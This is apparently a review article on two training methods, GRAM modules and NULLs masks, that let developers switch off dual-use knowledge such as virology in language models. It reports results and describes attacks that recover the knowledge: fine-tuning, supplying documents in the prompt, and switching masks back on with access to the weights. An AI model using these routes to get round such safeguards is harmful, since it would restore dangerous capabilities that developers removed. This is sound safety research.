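GRAM and the adapters both removed the topics about as well as filtering did, with a fifth of the compute. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM may have scored higher on the topics it kept because it trained on all four, and one technical subject can help with another. Its training also used topic text three or four times as often as the text's share of the data would imply, and this repetition probably helped too.

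The ratios for removed topics vary widely around their average. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. The averages imply roughly 0.7 for virology when its module is off. So a model with its cybersecurity module off still predicts cybersecurity papers as well as an ordinary model three quarters of the way through training. Most of this remaining ability can't be due to leakage from topic batches into the core, because the LoRA version, whose shared weights never trained on the topics, had similar ratios of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72. The model had learned a good deal about computers and physics from the general text.

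The effect does seem to be specific to the topic. In a sentence about how the herpes virus lies dormant, switching off the virology module raised the loss on words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly changed it on ordinary words. Roland and colleagues chose their example sentences to illustrate the effect, so the examples are weaker evidence than the averages.

They then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Between the smallest and largest, GRAM's ratio on removed topics fell from 0.70 to 0.42, and filtering's from 0.67 to 0.42. Their explanation is that a small model spends most of its training on general language, which it can learn from any text, while a large one goes on to learn things it can only learn from text on the topic. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes.

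### Sixteen settings

Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 on/off settings, but training never had more than one module on at a time, so any setting with several on is new to the network. Modules in the same layer add their outputs, but each also changes the input to modules in later layers, so they could easily have interfered.

GRAM's modules combined fairly well. Switching on all four lowered the ratio for virology from about 0.99, with only the virology module on, to 0.95, and for general text from 0.96 to 0.90. The LoRA adapters combined much less well. Switching on all four lowered virology from 0.95 to 0.78 and general text from 0.95 to 0.76. Roland and colleagues say they can't yet explain the difference. A likely contributor is that GRAM's core trained while modules were switched on and off, whereas each adapter trained on a frozen model with no other adapter present. The reported results cover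 six of the sixteen settings, with no module, one module or all four on, so pairs and triples remain to be checked.

A module can also be partly on. When Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance on the module's topic rose smoothly with that number, while performance on general text stayed flat. In the story model, they increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 without hurting general performance, although removal became slightly less effective as each topic's share of the text shrank.

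### When half the labels are missing

In the experiments above, every batch had a correct label. Roland and colleagues also trained models with 400 million parameters after hiding the labels on half of the text. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabeled text as general, so the shared weights learned whatever it contained. GRAM ran the core and all four modules on unlabeled text and updated all of them.

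With all modules off, GRAM's ratio on the four topics was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below their 0.99. Absorption would explain the result, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested this directly.

Roland and colleagues hid the labels at random, which is an easier test than real labeling errors would be. A classifier that labels web text tends to miss the same kind of document repeatedly, such as a forum post that discusses a pathogen in slang. If the labeled examples contain nothing similar, the module may not respond to the missed documents, and the core would then learn from them. The researchers list such errors as a subject for further research.

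### A mask for every article

A module per topic is practical for four topics or twenty, but a newspaper might demand that a developer remove a single article. Nobody can add a module for each of several million articles. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) instead give each source its own mask. They call the resulting models NULLs.

In their Wikipedia model, each MLP has 500 shared neurons, which are always on, and 8,000 others called sinks. Each article uses 100 of the sinks. A random number generator seeded with the article's title picks them, so the same title always produces the same mask and the program doesn't have to store it. Earlier networks that learned a series of tasks used random masks in a similar way, but for a hundred tasks rather than 6 million articles.

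The program multiplies the activations by the mask during training and use. A sink that is off outputs zero and receives no gradient, so training on an article updates only the shared neurons and that article's 100 sinks.

Each article's mask includes 100 of the 8,000 sinks, so any given sink has a 1 in 80 chance of being included. Two articles therefore share 100 × 1/80 = 1.25 sinks on average. With 6 million articles, each sink serves about 75,000 of them. Only the combination of 100 sinks is specific to an article, and there are about 10²³² possible combinations.

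### Why a fact settles in the sinks

The training does not identify which facts are specific to one article. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) had already proposed a reason why such facts should end up in the sinks anyway. Networks partly forget what they learn from one text while they train on others, and the sinks are better protected from this because they are switched off during training on most other texts.

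A simple calculation shows how the process could work. Suppose the model has learned a fact when b + s = 1, where b is the contribution of the shared neurons and s is the contribution of the article's sinks. Both start at 0. Each time the article appears, b and s each grow by a quarter of the gap between b + s and 1. Before the article appears again, updates from millions of other articles push b back to 0, while s keeps its value.

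After the first appearance, b and s are both 0.25. At the second, b starts from 0 again and the gap is 0.75, so each grows by about 0.19, which brings s to 0.44. After seven appearances, s is 0.87. The shared neurons learn very little from the seventh, which adds only 0.04 to b, because the sinks already store most of the fact.

If many articles contain the fact, the result is reversed. Each article has different sinks, which start at 0, but the shared neurons are trained on the fact again before they have lost it. As a result, b grows from 0.25 to 0.44 and keeps growing, which leaves less and less for the sinks of each new article to learn. In a real network, the sinks forget a little and the shared neurons don't forget everything, so the separation is less complete.

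If this account is right, sinks should work less well when more articles share them. When Ghosal and colleagues shrank the pool of sinks, the model did recall less with an article's mask on, and slightly more knowledge ended up in the shared neurons.

*Memorization Sinks* also explains why its design masks activations and not only gradients. Ghosal and colleagues first tried plain gradient masking, in which repeated texts could change only one group of neurons and all other texts could change only a second, general group. The model predicted new text worse than an ordinary model did, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated texts. Removing the neurons reserved for repeated texts did further harm, because the general neurons had come to depend on them. With sinks, the shared neurons learn from every text and are regularly trained while any given sink is masked. GRAM's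 random modules and occasional core updates address the same two problems.

*Memorization Sinks*, the 2025 design, also used masks based on the identity of each text, but it focuses on switching off the whole pool at once, which removes memorized passages in general. NULLs uses the masks to remove one source and keep the others.

### Removing one article, or seven books

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia's 6 million articles, going through them seven times. They turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions. For each question, they divided the probability of the right answer by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones, adjusting for length. They counted a fact as known if this truth ratio was above 1.

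To switch off an article, these tests run the model with the mask of the most similar other article, rather than with no sinks at all. This makes the test closer to resample ablation than to zero ablation. The choice is sensible, because a model never trained on the article could still learn from similar ones. But it means the result depends on what the most similar article contains as well as on what the shared neurons store.

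With the article switched off, truth ratios for facts that also appear in other articles barely changed, while most ratios for facts found only in that article fell close to zero. Ghosal and colleagues also trained a new model without the target articles. Facts missing from the new model were also missing from the masked one. Some facts found in only one article were present in both models, presumably because they could be guessed from other text. Two unlearning methods that retrain a finished model did much worse, since they damaged related facts in similar articles about as fast as they removed the target.

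A second model of the same size was trained on 5,000 sources, each a cluster of web pages on similar subjects, plus the seven Harry Potter books as one more source. Given the first words of the series, about Mr. and Mrs. Dursley of Privet Drive, the model mentioned Hogwarts when the books' mask was on. When the nearest web cluster's mask was on instead, it wrote about a city council. With that mask, its loss on the books and its answers to 200 questions about them matched those of a model that had never trained on the books.

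Ghosal and colleagues report no loss of general ability. The Wikipedia design recalled article facts about as well as an ordinary transformer of equal size, and a NULLs model averaged 56.0% on four multiple-choice tests, compared with 55.5% for the baseline. These tests can't show much, though, because both models scored 51 to 53% on one with two options per question, where guessing gives 50%.

### Absent or only silent

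Unlearning applied to a trained model often only suppresses the knowledge, and a little retraining brings it back. According to *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, most unlearning methods change the weights so little that further training only has to reconnect the parts of the network that held the knowledge.

Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their 800-million-parameter models on 512 passages from each removed topic, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes. MaxEnt's ratio on the removed topics rose from 0.46 to 0.91, so it recovered nearly all of the removed knowledge. The filtered models rose from 0.53 to 0.58, and GRAM rose from 0.54 to 0.63. The removed knowledge is therefore mostly absent from GRAM, though GRAM recovered nearly twice as much as the filtered models did, probably because its core had trained on half of the topic batches.

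The attack stayed the same size while the models and their training data grew. The table gives compute ratios on the removed topics before and after the attack, for models that kept virology and lost the other three topics.

| Parameters | Attack as a share of each topic's training text | Filtering, before and after | GRAM, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 22% | 0.67, 1.05 | 0.70, 1.09 |
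| 200 million | 5% | 0.54, 0.79 | 0.57, 0.84 |
| 800 million | 1.3% | 0.49, 0.58 | 0.49, 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.2% | 0.42, 0.45 | 0.42, 0.45 |

The attack completely undid the removal in the smallest models, with both filtering and GRAM. The largest models resisted it almost entirely, but the attack on them was about a hundred times smaller relative to what they had missed. An attack of fixed size is a fair test of resistance to someone who has only a few documents, but it provides little evidence about resistance to someone who downloads every public paper on virology.

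In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering against such an attacker. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, then fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of such text over 10,000 steps. That is nearly 600 times as many tokens as Roland and colleagues used. The filtered models still substantially resisted the attack, while earlier safeguards added after training had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps. GRAM closely matched filtering, so it would plausibly withstand the larger attack too, but nobody has tested this. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to restore part of the knowledge, even in filtered models.

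Missing labels weaken the removal. In the half-labeled test, the attack raised GRAM's ratio from 0.60 to 0.76, while filtering stayed at 0.85. GRAM kept some advantage over filtering, but almost two thirds of its original advantage came from suppression that a little training could undo.

For NULLs, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some of the Harry Potter text and measured its loss on the rest. With the books' mask off, it relearned the text about as fast as the model that had never trained on the books. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books recovered within ten steps. Automatically optimized prompts extracted no more of the text from the masked model than from the model that had never trained on it.

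These results apply to an attacker who can't choose the mask. The books are still in the weights, and anyone who has the weights and knows how the masks work can switch the books back on without any training. GRAM has the same problem if a developer releases the full model, but the developer can delete a module's weights first, because no other topic uses them. Sinks are harder to delete because articles share them. Ghosal and colleagues suggest permanently setting a source's sinks to zero, which would remove about 1.25 of every other article's 100 sinks. One deletion should do little harm, but each removes an eightieth of the remaining sinks, so about 55 deletions would remove half of the pool. A provider with thousands of removal requests would have to keep the weights private and rely on masking.

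### Objections to switchable knowledge

A capable model might make up for a missing module by inferring the missing facts from its remaining knowledge or by reading them in documents that the user supplies. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues also posted their results, raises this objection and offers two replies. Providers can monitor users' prompts, and an attacker who has to supply millions of tokens of virology is worse off than one who can simply ask.

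The answer is good, but only for models that run on the provider's own computers, because nobody can monitor the prompts once a developer has released the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information once it was in the prompt. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped with this, but none of the defenses they tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

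Larger GRAM models have lower compute ratios on removed topics, but each ratio compares a model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better at the removed topics in absolute terms. A 5-billion-parameter model at 42% of its baseline's training has had the equivalent of about 42 billion tokens, compared with less than 1 billion for the smallest model at 70%. A widening gap between performance with the knowledge switched on and off doesn't show whether the model can help someone build a weapon, which is what matters for safety.

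Filtering has the same limit as GRAM. If a model can infer something from general biology, withholding the virology papers by any method won't remove it. The developer could put more of biology in the module, but ordinary users would then lose that too. Roland and colleagues consider it an open question whether even filtering can separate such closely related abilities.

Both designs also require deciding before training what someone may later want to remove. GRAM needs a list of topics and labels for at least a good share of the text. NULLs needs only a name for each source, which often requires no extra labeling, but it can remove only the sources it was given. If a model is trained with one mask per article, it is hard to remove what it learned about a person who appears in thousands of articles. When the model is used, the program must also choose a mask by comparing the prompt with the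 text of each source. A question that draws on two articles gets the sinks of only one.

No chatbot uses either method so far. Developers turn a network that predicts text into an assistant by training it further on instructions and feedback. This training could spread a module's knowledge into the core or strengthen the separation between them, but neither group has tested its effect. Both groups mainly measured how well their models predict text and recall facts, so it's also unknown how much a missing module would hinder someone working on a real task.

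GRAM is also easy to implement incorrectly. Training programs usually add up the gradients from several small batches before they change any weights. When Roland and colleagues let this mix gradients from general text into the modules' updates, the ratio for kept topics in a 200-million-parameter model was 0.75, compared with 1.11 when they kept the gradients separate. Anthropic hasn't applied GRAM to any production model and isn't sure that it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

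Anthropic's products restrict access with classifiers, which check requests without changing the model's knowledge. Toohey (2026), in *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*, reports that when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes affected harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

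A cleverly worded request can sometimes get past a classifier, but it can't make a deleted module run. However, Anthropic could redraw a classifier's boundary between virology and the rest of biology within weeks. GRAM fixes that boundary when training begins, so moving it could require retraining the model.
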